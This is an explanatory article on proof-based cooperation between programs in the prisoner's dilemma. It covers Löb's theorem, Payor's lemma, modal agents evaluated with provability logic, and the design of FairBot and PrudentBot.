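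Each program can find the whole argument alone, because a proof that the other will cooperate does not have to follow the steps of either program. Line 1 comes from reading the two pieces of code, and the remaining lines are ordinary logic. If each program instead had to run the other to establish that it will cooperate, neither could ever start.

The proofs assume an unlimited search, but Critch (2016) proved a version of Löb's theorem that gives the same result for programs with a large enough finite limit.

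### Why the result is not mutual defection

Mutual defection also looks consistent. If both FairBots defect, it seems that neither has a proof that the other cooperates, so their rule requires both to defect. If the box meant "it is true that", FairBot's rule would require only that A be true exactly when B is, and both outcomes would satisfy it.

The box means "it is provable that", which is why the argument for mutual cooperation does not also work for mutual defection. To derive mutual defection in the same way, PA would first have to prove □¬A → ¬B, "if there is a proof that FairBot₁ defects, then FairBot₂ defects". But FairBot₂ defects only if there is *no* proof that FairBot₁ cooperates. A proof that FairBot₁ defects rules out a proof that it cooperates only if PA is consistent. PA cannot prove its own consistency, so it cannot prove □¬A → ¬B.

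The outcome depends on which move requires a proof and which is the default. FairBot cooperates if it proves that its opponent cooperates, and otherwise defects. If two programs instead cooperate unless they prove that their opponent defects, the same reasoning leads both to defect.

### What makes the cooperation robust

Two FairBots cooperate even if their programmers used different languages or coded formulas as numbers in different ways. The five-line proof depends only on line 1, which holds for any two programs that follow FairBot's rule. LaVictoire and colleagues describe this as cooperation without prior coordination, since neither programmer has to know what the other will submit.

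The two programs can search for proofs in different theories and still cooperate. Suppose FairBot₁ uses a theory T₁ and FairBot₂ uses T₂, and each theory contains all the axioms of PA. If PA proves that both programs cooperate, then T₁ and T₂ prove it too, so both programs find the proof they need and cooperate. PA proves this implication, which is line 4 with the box still standing for provability in PA. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that both programs cooperate, and therefore T₁ and T₂ prove it too.

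T₁ and T₂ may contradict each other. One FairBot could use PA+1, which adds the axiom that PA is consistent, and the other PA+¬Con(PA), which adds the axiom that it is not. They still cooperate, because the proof uses only what the theories share. Barasz and colleagues require a common theory to which Löb's theorem applies. Both programs' theories must prove everything the common theory proves, and the common theory must prove that they do. Other programs can still exploit the FairBot with the false axiom, so cooperation between FairBots requires less than safety against every opponent does.

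Slepnev wanted to state exactly which changes to a program leave this kind of cooperation intact. In *Loebian cooperation, version 2* (2012), he defined a set of programs by two conditions, given here without his limits on proof length. A program A belongs to the set if

- A cooperates only with programs that cooperate with A, and
- a fixed theory T proves that, for every program B, if T proves that A and B make the same move against each other, then A cooperates with B.

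Any two programs in the set cooperate. A proof in T that both cooperate would show that their moves match, so both would cooperate. By Löb's theorem, T therefore proves that both cooperate, and they do. The set includes different implementations of Slepnev's algorithm, and versions that search somewhat longer proofs or use theories stronger than T.

Any two members also form a program equilibrium. A player who switched to another program could gain only by defecting against a cooperator, which the first condition rules out. Two FairBots form an equilibrium for the same reason.

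FairBot does not cooperate with every opponent that would be worth cooperating with. FairBot and CliqueBot defect against each other, because CliqueBot cooperates only with programs whose source code is identical to its own. FairBot also defects against some programs that cooperate with it, such as one that cooperates unless PA proves 0 = 1. That program always cooperates, but PA cannot prove this without proving its own consistency. A FairBot that used PA+1 would find a proof and cooperate.

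Demski's *Comparing Payor & Löb* (2025) treats this kind of sensitivity as a practical weakness. An agent that is nearly certain that two theories are sound should not care much which one it uses, but the choice can determine whether cooperation based on Löb's theorem succeeds. Demski is mainly concerned with general decision procedures that search for proofs about the results of each action, where he considers the problem especially serious.

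### Payor's lemma

In 2023 Critch proposed a different route to cooperation, based on a lemma by James Payor.

**Payor's lemma.** If PA ⊢ □(□P → P) → P, then PA ⊢ P.

The proof takes six lines.

1. PA ⊢ P → (□P → P). If P is true, then it is true under any further condition.
2. PA ⊢ □P → □(□P → P), from line 1 by the first two laws of the box.
3. PA ⊢ □(□P → P) → P, by assumption.
4. PA ⊢ □P → P, from lines 2 and 3.
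5. PA ⊢ □(□P → P), from line 4 by the first law.
6. PA ⊢ P, from lines 3 and 5.

Line 4 is the assumption of Löb's theorem, so Payor's lemma assumes at least as much as Löb's theorem and reaches the same conclusion. But its proof is simpler, because it needs neither the third law, □P → □□P, nor a sentence that refers to itself.

*Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* (2023), also by Critch, explains the lemma using a group of people as an example. Let P be "everyone in the group cooperates". Critch calls the group trustworthy if □P → P holds, meaning that if the group verifies that it will cooperate, then it will. This can fail, since a formal verifier can have bugs and a group of people can misunderstand itself. By the lemma, if a group will cooperate once it has verified that it is trustworthy, then it will cooperate.

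Critch's *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* (2023) turns this into a theorem about three agents, each with its own proof system that contains PA. Let E be "all three agents cooperate", and let □E now mean that all three systems prove E. Each agent cooperates if its own system proves □E → E. So if all three systems prove □E → E, all three agents cooperate, or in symbols □(□E → E) → E. By Payor's lemma, E is provable.

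Three agents that each look for a proof that the other two cooperate would also succeed, but the proof is more nested, with one agent reasoning about a second agent's reasoning about the third. Critch estimated that his argument takes about six lines of logic, compared with about 18 for one that first proves Löb's theorem.

For two players, the rule for an agent A facing an opponent B becomes

A ↔ □(□A → B),

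where A and B also stand for the sentences that each cooperates. The agent looks for a proof that its opponent would cooperate if the agent provably cooperated. Payor described the idea as examining the opponent's reasoning while assuming that whenever the opponent checks whether the agent cooperates, the answer is yes. This assumption stops the regress of each player reasoning about the other.

If B is a FairBot, it cooperates whenever there is a proof that A does, so the sentence A tries to prove, □A → B, follows immediately from B's code. A therefore cooperates, PA can prove that it does, and FairBot finds this proof and cooperates too.

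Payor also showed that his agent is unexploitable. If A cooperates, there is a proof of □A → B. PA can prove that this proof exists, and hence that A cooperates, so □A is also provable. Together, the proofs of □A → B and □A give a proof of B. If PA is sound, the opponent therefore cooperates. The converse also holds, because any proof of B extends to a proof of □A → B. So A cooperates exactly when PA proves that B does, which is FairBot's rule. The new agent makes the same moves as FairBot against every opponent, and its advantage is that it is easier to reason about.

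Payor disliked proofs by Löb's theorem because they make cooperation self-fulfilling. He wanted an agent to see that mutual cooperation is possible and choose it. His *Some constructions for proof-based cooperation without Löb* (2023) lists five ways to arrange cooperation. In one, the members of a group delegate the decision to a shared process, which acts only if it proves that its action would lead everyone to cooperate. While writing up the list, he noticed that this construction also yields a proof of Löb's theorem, and concluded that the two approaches might be closer than he had thought. He later added that his constructions did seem to have a better foundation, but that he could not yet explain why.

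### Defection by default and consistency

A reader of Critch's post objected that these rules give an agent a self-destructive property, and asked why anyone would build such an agent. In logic, "if X then Y" is true whenever X is false. An agent that proved its own cooperation unprovable would therefore have proved □A → B for any opponent, and it would cooperate even with DefectBot.

Payor answered that the agent will never find such a proof. If PA is consistent, it never proves that a sentence is unprovable. He suggested that the construction works because "two different weirdnesses are canceling each other out".

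The answer protects the agent, but it relies on PA's consistency. Another program must still reason in PA+1 to predict that Payor's agent defects against DefectBot, just as it must with FairBot. The new rule makes it easier to prove that agents cooperate, but not that they defect.

Payor attributed the difficulty to the box, which covers proofs of any length. A theory can establish that a sentence has no proof of up to, say, a million symbols by checking every text up to that length, without any assumption about consistency. He sketched an agent that searches through longer and longer proofs and assumes that its own cooperation takes only slightly longer to prove than its opponent's. He thought this version was still too quick to assume that the opponent would find a proof of the agent's cooperation.

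### Cooperation with probabilities

Payor's lemma also attracted interest because it might work for agents that are uncertain, whereas Löb's theorem does not carry over to probabilities. As Demski explains, a person can be confident that their belief about a claim is accurate without thinking the claim likely, for example when they are confident the claim is false.

The proof of Payor's lemma assumes less about the box. The step from line 1 to line 2 works as long as confidence in one sentence carries over to any sentence it provably implies. Probability has this property, since the implied sentence is at least as likely as the first. *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* (2023) therefore interprets the box as "has a probability above p" and proves the lemma in the theory that came out of MIRI's November 2012 workshop, where sentences can refer to their own probabilities.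 In the resulting version of Critch's theorem, each agent has its own confidence threshold, and the group cooperates when the evidence that it will cooperate exceeds every member's threshold.

No program can compute the probabilities this requires. The author later called the post's framing "somewhat confused" but stood by some of its intuitions. LessWrong's wiki entry *Payor's Lemma*, last edited in May 2026, still describes a probabilistic generalization only as a possibility. Critch's rule also assumes a known game in which everyone agrees on what counts as cooperating. Demski tried to turn the lemma into a general decision procedure but had not found one for the probabilistic case.

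## Modal agents and how provability logic decides their games

Each match so far has needed its own argument. Two copies of FairBot took one use of Löb's theorem, two separate implementations took a longer proof, and the match with DefectBot depended on what PA cannot prove. Barasz and colleagues defined a class of programs, the *modal agents*, whose matches with each other can all be decided by the same short calculation. The class includes FairBot but not CliqueBot.

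The calculation uses *provability logic*, or GL (after Gödel and Löb). Its formulas are built from letters that stand for sentences, the constants ⊤ (true) and ⊥ (false), the usual connectives and the box, with no numbers and no "for every". GL combines ordinary propositional logic with the laws of the box and Löb's theorem. According to *A primer on provability logic*, users of GL do not need to memorize its axioms, because they can rely on its exact match with PA. GL proves a formula exactly when PA proves every sentence obtained by replacing the formula's letters with sentences of arithmetic. GL is also much simpler than PA, because a program can always work out whether GL proves a given formula, which is impossible for PA.

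### What counts as a modal agent

The move of a modal agent depends only on what is provable about its opponent's moves, both against the agent itself and against simpler modal agents. Formally, X is a modal agent of *rank* k if there are modal agents Y₁, …, Yₙ of rank lower than k and a formula φ of GL such that, for every opponent Z, PA proves

X(Z) ↔ φ(Z(X), Z(Y₁), …, Z(Yₙ)).

As before, X(Z) is the sentence "X cooperates with Z". The formula φ must be *fully modalized*, meaning that every letter in it is inside a box.

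An agent of rank 0 has no simpler agents to refer to, so its formula contains at most one letter, p, which stands for "the opponent cooperates with this agent". FairBot's formula is □p. CooperateBot's is ⊤ and DefectBot's is ⊥, which satisfy the requirement trivially because they contain no letters. The formula of a rank 1 agent can also depend on how its opponent treats agents of rank 0, as PrudentBot's does with DefectBot. Ranks prevent an endless regress because every chain of references to simpler agents stops at rank 0. Barasz and colleagues compare this to Russell's theory of types, which keeps sets from containing themselves.

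Without the boxes, a match could have several consistent outcomes or none. Suppose a copier cooperates if and only if its opponent cooperates, and a contrarian cooperates if and only if its opponent defects. When two copiers meet, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both satisfy their rules, and nothing selects between them. When a copier meets a contrarian, no outcome satisfies both rules, because the copier would have to cooperate exactly when it defects. Wiebe van der Hoek, Cees Witteveen and Michael Wooldridge had earlier proposed to settle matches by looking for outcomes that fit both players' rules. Barasz and colleagues object that many interesting matches have several such outcomes or none, so the proposal does not amount to an algorithm.

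### Why every match has exactly one outcome

In a match between two FairBots, let p be "FairBot₁ cooperates" and q be "FairBot₂ cooperates". Their rules are p ↔ □q and q ↔ □p. Substituting the rule for q into the rule for p gives p ↔ □□p, an equation with p on both sides. A formula that solves such an equation is a *fixed point*. Two theorems of GL guarantee that a solution exists and is essentially unique.

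**Fixed-point theorem.** If every occurrence of p in φ(p) is inside a box, then there is a formula ψ, not containing p, such that GL ⊢ ψ ↔ φ(ψ).

**Uniqueness theorem.** If every occurrence of p in φ(p) is inside a box, and A and B are sentences of arithmetic such that PA ⊢ A ↔ φ(A) and PA ⊢ B ↔ φ(B), then PA ⊢ A ↔ B.

Famous fixed points include the solutions of p ↔ ¬□p and p ↔ □p. The first equation describes Gödel's sentence, which is equivalent to its own unprovability. Its solution is ¬□⊥, the statement that PA is consistent. The second describes a sentence equivalent to its own provability. Leon Henkin asked whether such a sentence is provable, and Löb's 1955 paper showed that it is, so the solution is ⊤. The *Primer* adds that a program can compute ψ from φ, and that the theorems also hold for several equations with several unknowns.

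For a match between two modal agents X and Y, the argument goes as follows.

1. Work out the matches that involve simpler agents first. By the time the argument reaches X and Y, each of those matches has a formula without letters.
2. Substitute Y's rule into X's rule. The result is an equation for X(Y) alone, in which X(Y) appears only inside boxes.
3. By the fixed-point theorem, some formula ψ without letters solves the equation.
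4. The source code of X and Y guarantees that the sentence "X cooperates with Y" solves it too. By the uniqueness theorem, PA proves that this sentence is equivalent to ψ.

A formula without letters is a statement about provability in PA and is either true or false, so X has exactly one move against Y. The formula ψ depends only on the formulas of the two agents and of the simpler agents they consult, not on other features of the source code. FairBots written by different programmers must therefore get the same result as two exact copies.

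A rule may mention the agent's own move. Let P be "the agent cooperates" and Q be "its opponent cooperates with it". Slepnev's rule of 2010 is P ↔ □(P ↔ Q), and Payor's is P ↔ □(□P → Q). Barasz and colleagues prove that such rules add no new agents, because the fixed-point theorem turns each into an equivalent rule without P on the right-hand side. Slepnev's and Payor's rules both reduce to FairBot's, P ↔ □Q. The title of an online post, *Is there only one FairBot?*, refers to how people keep arriving at the same program.

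### Why CliqueBot is not a modal agent

Barasz and colleagues call two agents *behaviourally equivalent* if PA proves, for every opponent, that both make the same move against it. A modal agent makes the same move against both, because its formula refers to the opponent only through sentences such as "the opponent cooperates with this agent". If PA proves two sentences equivalent, replacing one with the other does not change whether the formula is true, even inside a box.

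CliqueBot can treat two programs differently even when PA proves that they behave identically. For example, a program could store CliqueBot's source code as data and cooperate only with opponents whose code matches it. PA can prove that this program makes the same move as CliqueBot against every opponent. But its own code is different, so CliqueBot defects against it while cooperating with CliqueBot. No modal agent could treat the two differently. A copy of CliqueBot with a few extra spaces would not be an example, because it compares opponents with its own text and so already behaves differently from the original.

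### Computing a match level by level

Kripke frames give a mechanical way to solve the equations. *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* describes these frames as directed graphs of possible worlds, in which logicians evaluate formulas of GL. □A is true at a world if A is true at every world its arrows lead to. For formulas without letters, a single chain of worlds is enough, numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, with arrows from each world to all the lower ones. These worlds are called *levels*, and □A is true at a level if A is true at every lower level.

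The procedure for a match between two modal agents is then:

1. List every boxed statement in the rules of the two agents, along with those in any matches against simpler agents that the rules mention.
2. At level 0, mark every boxed statement as true, because there is no lower level where it could fail. Compute each move from these values.
3. At each higher level, mark □A as true if A was true at every lower level, and as false otherwise. Compute the moves again.
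4. Stop when two successive levels agree on every boxed statement. The moves at that point are the outcome.

The procedure works only if the formulas are fully modalized, meaning that every statement about the opponent is inside a box. The moves at each level then depend only on moves at lower levels. If a letter were outside a box, as in the copier's rule, an agent's move would depend on its opponent's move at the same level, and the calculation could not start.

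The table gives two matches, with C for cooperation and D for defection.

| Level | Both FairBots, against each other | FairBot, against DefectBot | DefectBot, against FairBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | C | C | D |
| 1 | C | D | D |
| 2 | C | D | D |
| All higher levels | C | D | D |

Two FairBots cooperate at level 0 because every boxed statement is true there. At level 1, both cooperate again because each one's opponent cooperated at level 0, and the same happens at every later level. FairBot also cooperates with DefectBot at level 0, but DefectBot defects there. The statement "it is provable that DefectBot cooperates" is therefore false from level 1 on, and FairBot defects.

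The move that requires a proof prevails over the default because every proof search succeeds at level 0. Each program therefore starts with that move, which for FairBot is cooperation.

Some matches take longer to settle. Suppose the contrarian has a box, so that it cooperates if and only if it proves that its opponent defects, and it plays FairBot, which is the copier with a box. Both cooperate at level 0. At level 1, FairBot still cooperates but the contrarian defects. From level 2 on, both defect. Adding the boxes gives the match between the copier and the contrarian exactly one consistent outcome, when it previously had none.

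### Why the moves settle, and why the settled move is the real one

*Modal combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* gives a short proof that the moves eventually stop changing as the level increases. If □A is false at some level, then A is false at a lower level. That lower level is also below every higher level, so □A stays false from then on. A boxed statement can therefore change only once, from true to false. A modal agent's move is a combination of finitely many boxed statements, so it can change only finitely many times.

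The stopping rule works because the values of the boxed statements at one level determine their values at the next. If nothing changes between two successive levels, nothing will change later. The number of levels to compute therefore grows no faster than the number of boxed statements. Deciding whether GL proves an arbitrary formula is harder. The *Primer* states that this problem is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is at least as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory. But the difficult cases involve letters, and no letters remain in a match between two modal agents.

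A program's move at a low level can differ from its actual move. At level 0, □⊥ is true, as if PA were inconsistent, so FairBot cooperates with DefectBot there. The axiom that PA+1 adds to PA, ¬□⊥, is true from level 1 on. The axiom that PA+2 adds, ¬□□⊥, is true from level 2 on, and so forth. PA proves a formula without sentence letters if and only if the formula is true at every level, and PA+n proves it if and only if it is true from level n on.

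Suppose an agent's move is C from level n on. Then PA+n proves that the agent cooperates. If PA is sound, so is PA+n, and the agent does cooperate. The same reasoning applies to D. When LaVictoire announced the preprint, he described this as evaluating the outcome assuming that PA is consistent, PA+1 is consistent, and so on.

The level at which a match settles also shows which theory can prove its outcome. FairBot cooperates with itself at every level, so PA proves that it cooperates. Its move against DefectBot settles only at level 1. The Arbital encyclopedia entry *Modal combat* gives the fixed point for this match as □⊥. This formula is true only at level 0, so PA+1 can disprove it but PA cannot.

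### Software and machine-checked proofs

The program by Bárász and Herreshoff uses these properties of Kripke frames to find the outcome of a match. They ran it on the examples in the 2014 paper to check the written proofs, and it was fast enough for all of them.

The method also relies on general theorems about GL, some of which now have computer-verified proofs. In *Mechanising Gödel–Löb Provability Logic in HOL Light*, Maggesi and Perini Brogi (2023) used HOL Light, a proof assistant that checks every step, to prove that GL is sound and complete for possible-world semantics. This means that GL proves exactly the formulas that hold at every world of the appropriate frames. They also built a prototype theorem prover for GL in HOL Light.

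A. M. Berns formalized the modal agents in *Formalized agent foundations* (2026), a library for the proof assistant Lean 4. Duclaux and colleagues call its ModalAgents component the closest prior work to their own Lean formalization, which covers programs with a limited proof search. Berns kept the unlimited box of the 2014 paper, so a statement counts as provable however long its proof is. The library therefore has no measure of proof length, and no evaluator for running the programs.

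### Agents that differ only at low levels

*Is there only one FairBot?* suggests that FairBot may be the only agent of rank 0 that is unexploitable and cooperates with itself. One reader, working with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, found that this is true for agents whose rules have no nested boxes. Up to equivalence, an unexploitable agent of this kind must have one of the rules ⊥, □⊥, □Q ∧ ¬□⊥ or □Q. Only □Q, FairBot's rule, makes two copies cooperate.

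The suggestion fails for rules with nested boxes. For example, an agent with the rule □□Q cooperates if PA proves that PA proves that its opponent cooperates. Two copies of this agent cooperate at every level, and the agent is unexploitable if PA is sound. A sound PA proves □Q exactly when it proves Q, so in practice the new agent, like FairBot, cooperates exactly when PA proves that its opponent does. It differs from FairBot in what other programs can prove about it. Against DefectBot, the new agent cooperates at levels 0 and 1 and defects only from level 2. PA+1 proves that FairBot defects against DefectBot, but proving this of the new agent requires PA+2. PrudentBot looks for such a proof in PA+1, so it cooperates with FairBot and defects against the new agent.

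### Other games

The definition extends to any game with finitely many players and moves. In *Modal combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma*, an agent has one formula for each possible move, and GL must prove that exactly one of them is true. The definition must also specify which player the agent is, since different players may have different moves. Levels work as before.

In the prisoner's dilemma, modal agents allow an equilibrium that the two players could not improve on even by switching programs together. For example, one player can submit FairBot and the other PrudentBot. The post shows that some other games have no equilibrium when modal agents play them. One is matching pennies, in which each player shows heads or tails, and one player wins if the coins match and the other if they differ. In the ordinary game, the players are in equilibrium when both choose heads or tails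 with equal probability. If they submit modal agents instead, either player can beat any strategy of the other almost every time, even one that picks an agent at random.

The argument uses a program that at each level makes the move that would have beaten its opponent's move one level below. A modal agent's move eventually settles, so this program settles on the winning reply. The program is not itself a modal agent, because it has to follow its opponent through infinitely many levels. But a version that stops adjusting after some level N is a modal agent, and with a large enough N it beats every agent on any given finite list. A player who picks an agent at random must put nearly all the probability on some finite list, because the modal agents can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. The other player can then submit a program that beats every agent on that list. In an equilibrium, both players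 would therefore have to win with certainty, which is impossible.

The problem is that each agent's move is deterministic. The post fixes this with agents that choose from a fixed set of lotteries over their moves, based on what they can prove about the other players' probabilities. Every game then has an equilibrium again, because players can submit agents that always use the lotteries from an equilibrium of the ordinary game.

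Another example uses the low levels in a modified prisoner's dilemma. Mutual defection gives each player 1, mutual cooperation gives each player 2, and a lone defector gets 10 while the lone cooperator gets nothing. Two PrudentBots get 2 each. They would average 5 each if a fair lottery decided which one defects and which cooperates. The players have no shared lottery, but suitable agents can create one.

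Row picks at random between agents X₁ and X₂. Both end up doing the opposite of what their opponent does, but X₁ cooperates at level 0 and X₂ defects there. Column picks at random between Y₁, which cooperates if its opponent cooperates at level 0, and Y₂, which cooperates if its opponent defects at level 0. The move at level 0 has no effect on payoffs, so it can serve as a signal. X₁ exploits Y₁ and X₂ exploits Y₂, while in the other two pairings Column's agent exploits Row's. Each player therefore gets the 10 half the time.

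These four agents do not form an equilibrium, because Column could submit DefectBot and exploit both X₁ and X₂. The post constructs an equilibrium with the same average payoff, in which the players choose among infinitely many agents of ever higher rank. It also proves that unbounded rank is necessary, because no equilibrium gives either player more than 2 on average if the agents' rank is limited.

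One commenter praised the post but doubted that the subject was worth pursuing, calling modal combat "increasingly deprecated" compared with the study of decision theory through logical inductors. Barasz and colleagues had already pointed out a limit of the approach in games with several good outcomes. The natural counterparts of FairBot and PrudentBot turn any finite game between themselves into a coordination or bargaining problem. If the players have to divide a prize, for example, such agents can hold each other to a division that both look for, but provability logic does not determine which division their programmers should choose.

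## PrudentBot and the exploitation of unconditional cooperators

FairBot gets 2 points against CooperateBot when it could safely get 3 by defecting. It cooperates because it checks only whether its opponent cooperates, not whether the opponent would stop if FairBot defected.

The participants in the April 2013 workshop looked for a modal agent without this weakness. LaVictoire wrote in his announcement that they wanted an unexploitable agent that cooperates with itself and with FairBot but defects against CooperateBot and similar programs.

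### How PrudentBot decides

PrudentBot cooperates with an opponent X if and only if

- PA proves that X cooperates with PrudentBot (the cooperation check), and
- PA+1 proves that X defects against DefectBot (the DefectBot check).

The cooperation check is FairBot's rule, so PrudentBot is unexploitable for the same reason FairBot is. The DefectBot check tests whether X's cooperation depends on what its opponent does. CooperateBot fails this check because it cooperates even with DefectBot.

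As a formula, the rule is

PB(X) ↔ □X(PB) ∧ □(¬□⊥ → ¬X(DB)).

The box stands for provability in PA in both places. PA+1 proves a sentence S exactly when PA proves "if PA is consistent, then S."

### PrudentBot's matches

The level procedure first requires each opponent's moves against DefectBot. At every level, CooperateBot cooperates with DefectBot and DefectBot defects against itself. FairBot cooperates with DefectBot at level 0 and defects from level 1 onward.

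At level 0, every boxed statement is true, including □⊥, so the sentence "if PA is consistent, X defects against DefectBot" is true there whatever X does. The DefectBot check therefore depends only on X's moves from level 1 on.

The table gives PrudentBot's own moves.

| Level | Against FairBot | Against PrudentBot | Against DefectBot | Against CooperateBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | C | C | C | C |
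| 1 | C | C | D | C |
| 2 and higher | C | C | D | D |

*Against DefectBot*, the cooperation check fails from level 1, because DefectBot defected at level 0.

Against CooperateBot, the cooperation check succeeds at every level. The DefectBot check succeeds at level 1, since only level 0 lies below it, but fails from level 2 onward because CooperateBot cooperates with DefectBot at level 1. PrudentBot therefore defects and gets 3 points.

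The DefectBot check succeeds at every level against FairBot, because FairBot defects against DefectBot from level 1 onward. PrudentBot's move therefore depends only on the cooperation check, which is the same as FairBot's rule. Löb's theorem then implies that the two programs cooperate, just as it does for two FairBots.

*Against another PrudentBot*, the result is the same, because PrudentBot also defects against DefectBot from level 1.

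PA+1 proves that PrudentBot defects against DefectBot, but PA+2 is needed to prove that it defects against CooperateBot. PrudentBot would cooperate with CooperateBot if PA+1 proved the false sentence "CooperateBot defects against DefectBot". Ruling this out requires the consistency of PA+1, which is provable in PA+2 but not in PA+1.

### Why the DefectBot check needs a stronger theory

Suppose PrudentBot ran both checks in PA. Its rule would be

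P(X) ↔ □X(P) ∧ □¬X(DB).

This version also cooperates with DefectBot at level 0 and defects from level 1 onward, but its DefectBot check now takes level 0 into account. When it meets a copy of itself, it searches for a PA proof that the copy defects against DefectBot. No such proof exists, because the copy cooperates with DefectBot at level 0, so both copies defect from level 1 onward.

The version that uses only PA defects against every modal agent. It cooperates only if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with one agent and defects against another, and PA cannot prove both about any modal agent. A commenter on LaVictoire's announcement gave the general reason. At level 0 all boxed statements are true, so a modal agent makes the same move there against every opponent. If PA proves that the agent cooperates with one opponent, then the agent cooperates with all of them at level 0, and PA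 cannot prove that it defects against any.

Moving both checks to PA+1 does not help, because proving that the program defects against DefectBot then requires PA+2. The DefectBot check has to use a stronger theory than the cooperation check.

Barasz and colleagues note that running the DefectBot check in PA+n with a large n lets PrudentBot cooperate with more programs without making it less safe, since safety depends only on the cooperation check. For example, a PrudentBot that runs its DefectBot check in PA+2 cooperates with the agent whose rule is □□Q, while the original PrudentBot defects against it.

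Two PrudentBots can still fail to cooperate if their programmers chose different theories. According to a comment by one of the paper's authors on the announcement, they cooperate if and only if each one's DefectBot check uses a theory that proves the consistency of the theory in the other's cooperation check. A PrudentBot that uses PA for its cooperation check and PA+1 for its DefectBot check therefore defects against one that uses PA+1 and PA+2, because PA+1 does not prove its own consistency. One that uses PA and PA+100 cooperates with the original, and also with one that uses PA+99 and PA+1000. FairBots don't need their theories to match in this way, so PrudentBot is somewhat less robust than FairBot in exchange for its extra point against CooperateBot.

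These results assume an unlimited proof search. Critch, Dennis and Russell asked in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022) whether a PrudentBot with a limited search exists, and Duclaux and colleagues have since defined one.

### Why PrudentBot has to consult a third program

PrudentBot's move against X depends on how X would treat DefectBot, which seems odd because DefectBot takes no part in their match. Barasz and colleagues found such references "a bit clunky", but they proved that no agent of rank 0, meaning one that refers to no other agent, can do as well.

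**Theorem.** Let X be a modal agent of rank 0. If PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot, then PA proves that X cooperates with CooperateBot.

Let φ(p) be X's formula, where p stands for "the opponent cooperates with X".

1. PA ⊢ X(CB) ↔ φ(⊤), because CooperateBot always cooperates.
2. PA ⊢ X(FB) ↔ φ(□X(FB)), because FairBot cooperates with X exactly when PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot.
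3. PA ⊢ X(FB), by assumption.
4. PA ⊢ □X(FB), from line 3 by the first law of the box. PA therefore proves that □X(FB) is equivalent to ⊤.
5. PA ⊢ φ(□X(FB)) ↔ φ(⊤), because replacing a sentence with a provably equivalent one does not affect whether a formula is true.
6. PA ⊢ X(CB), from lines 1, 2, 3 and 5.

The assumption holds whenever FairBot cooperates with X, because FairBot does so only if PA proves that X cooperates with it. An agent of rank 0 therefore cannot both achieve mutual cooperation with FairBot and exploit CooperateBot.

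Some modal agents choose their move using only what is provable about the opponent's move against them. If such an agent provably cooperates with FairBot, then FairBot provably cooperates in return, just as CooperateBot does. The two opponents differ only in how they respond to defection, which shows in their matches against DefectBot.

One reader of the announcement thought it obvious that a program should cooperate if it can prove that its opponent cooperates if and only if it does, and was puzzled that PrudentBot seems to violate this principle. Slepnev's rule from 2010, P ↔ □(P ↔ Q), follows it. Against CooperateBot, Q is always true, so the rule becomes P ↔ □P, and by Löb's theorem the program cooperates.

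The principle fails because "if and only if" in logic means only that two sentences are both true or both false. Once the program cooperates, "CooperateBot cooperates if and only if I do" is true because both of them cooperate. The decision should depend on what CooperateBot would have done if the program had defected. Another commenter replied that nobody yet had a good formal account of such counterfactuals about a fixed program's output.

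### Designs without a third program

Readers have proposed several agents of rank 0 that exploit CooperateBot. By the theorem, all of them must give up mutual cooperation with FairBot. One proposal from the 2013 comments adds a condition to Slepnev's rule:

P ↔ ¬□⊥ ∧ □(P ↔ Q).

This agent defects if PA is inconsistent, and otherwise cooperates if it proves that both players make the same move. It defects against CooperateBot at every level, and two copies of it cooperate with each other from level 1 up. But because it defects at level 0, PA cannot prove that it cooperates with FairBot, so FairBot defects against it.

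The proposer argued that FairBot was at fault. If PA were inconsistent, FairBot would cooperate with everyone, so the right response would be to defect. FairBot cannot prove that PA is consistent, so it cannot rule out this justified defection. It therefore defects because of what the agent would do if PA were inconsistent. Another commenter found this interesting but still expected a good decision theory to achieve mutual cooperation with FairBot.

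A later design uses a weak theory W and a strong theory S. The program defects if W proves that its opponent cooperates with it. Otherwise it cooperates if S proves this, and defects if S does not. The idea is that an unconditional cooperator's move is easy to prove, while the move of an opponent that responds to the program takes a stronger theory. The design also avoids asking how the opponent would behave in a match that is not taking place. With PA as W and PA+1 as S, the rule is

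P ↔ ¬□Q ∧ □(¬□⊥ → Q).

The program always defects against CooperateBot because □Q is true at every level. When two copies of the program play each other, both defect at level 0 because □Q is true there. From level 1 on, □Q is false because the opponent defected at level 0. The other condition does not depend on level 0, so it remains true and both copies cooperate.

The program does not contradict the theorem, because it does not get FairBot to cooperate. If FairBot did cooperate, it would have found a proof that the program cooperates. PA could check that proof and so prove that FairBot cooperates. The program would then defect, contradicting FairBot's proof. So if the theories are sound, both defect. The same holds for a FairBot that searches for proofs in PA+1 or a stronger theory, since PA can check those proofs too.

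The design also fails to cooperate with PrudentBot. PrudentBot cooperates only if PA proves that its opponent cooperates, and PA never proves this about a program that defects at level 0.

Another idea is to replace DefectBot with the agent's own hypothetical defection. Payor's rule asks whether the opponent would cooperate if the agent provably cooperated. A prudent version could also ask whether the opponent would defect if the agent provably defected:

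P ↔ □(□P → Q) ∧ □(□¬P → ¬Q).

This agent defects against everyone. At level 0, both □P and □¬P are true, so an opponent would have to both cooperate and defect at that level to meet the two conditions. If the second condition also assumes that PA is consistent, the conflict disappears, and the agent cooperates with itself and with FairBot. But it again cooperates with CooperateBot, as the theorem requires. If PA is consistent, the agent never provably defects, so the added condition holds whatever the opponent does.

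### Whether a program should exploit CooperateBot

Some people would count FairBot's behaviour towards CooperateBot as a virtue, because FairBot repays an opponent that trusts it completely. LaVictoire and colleagues discussed this objection in a section of their paper and concluded that PrudentBot's behaviour is more reasonable for a rational agent. They thought the objection came from treating CooperateBot too much like a person.

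"Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma" gives the example of someone with a cold who is deciding whether to go out. This person would rather stay at home and not infect anyone. The virus also has a "choice", since it could mutate and make its host ill enough to need a hospital, where it might start a serious outbreak, though cold viruses are very unlikely to do this. With suitable payoffs, the two are in a prisoner's dilemma in which the virus plays CooperateBot. The person cooperates by going out and infecting friends, and defects by staying at home. Nobody feels obliged to infect their friends because the virus didn't mutate.

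The paper calls the example facetious but uses it to argue that the world is not already divided into agents and other things. LaVictoire wrote that any natural phenomenon that does not predict a player's actions can be regarded as a CooperateBot or a DefectBot. On that view, a program that rewards every CooperateBot would also make concessions to inanimate objects, such as rocks that do not fall on it.

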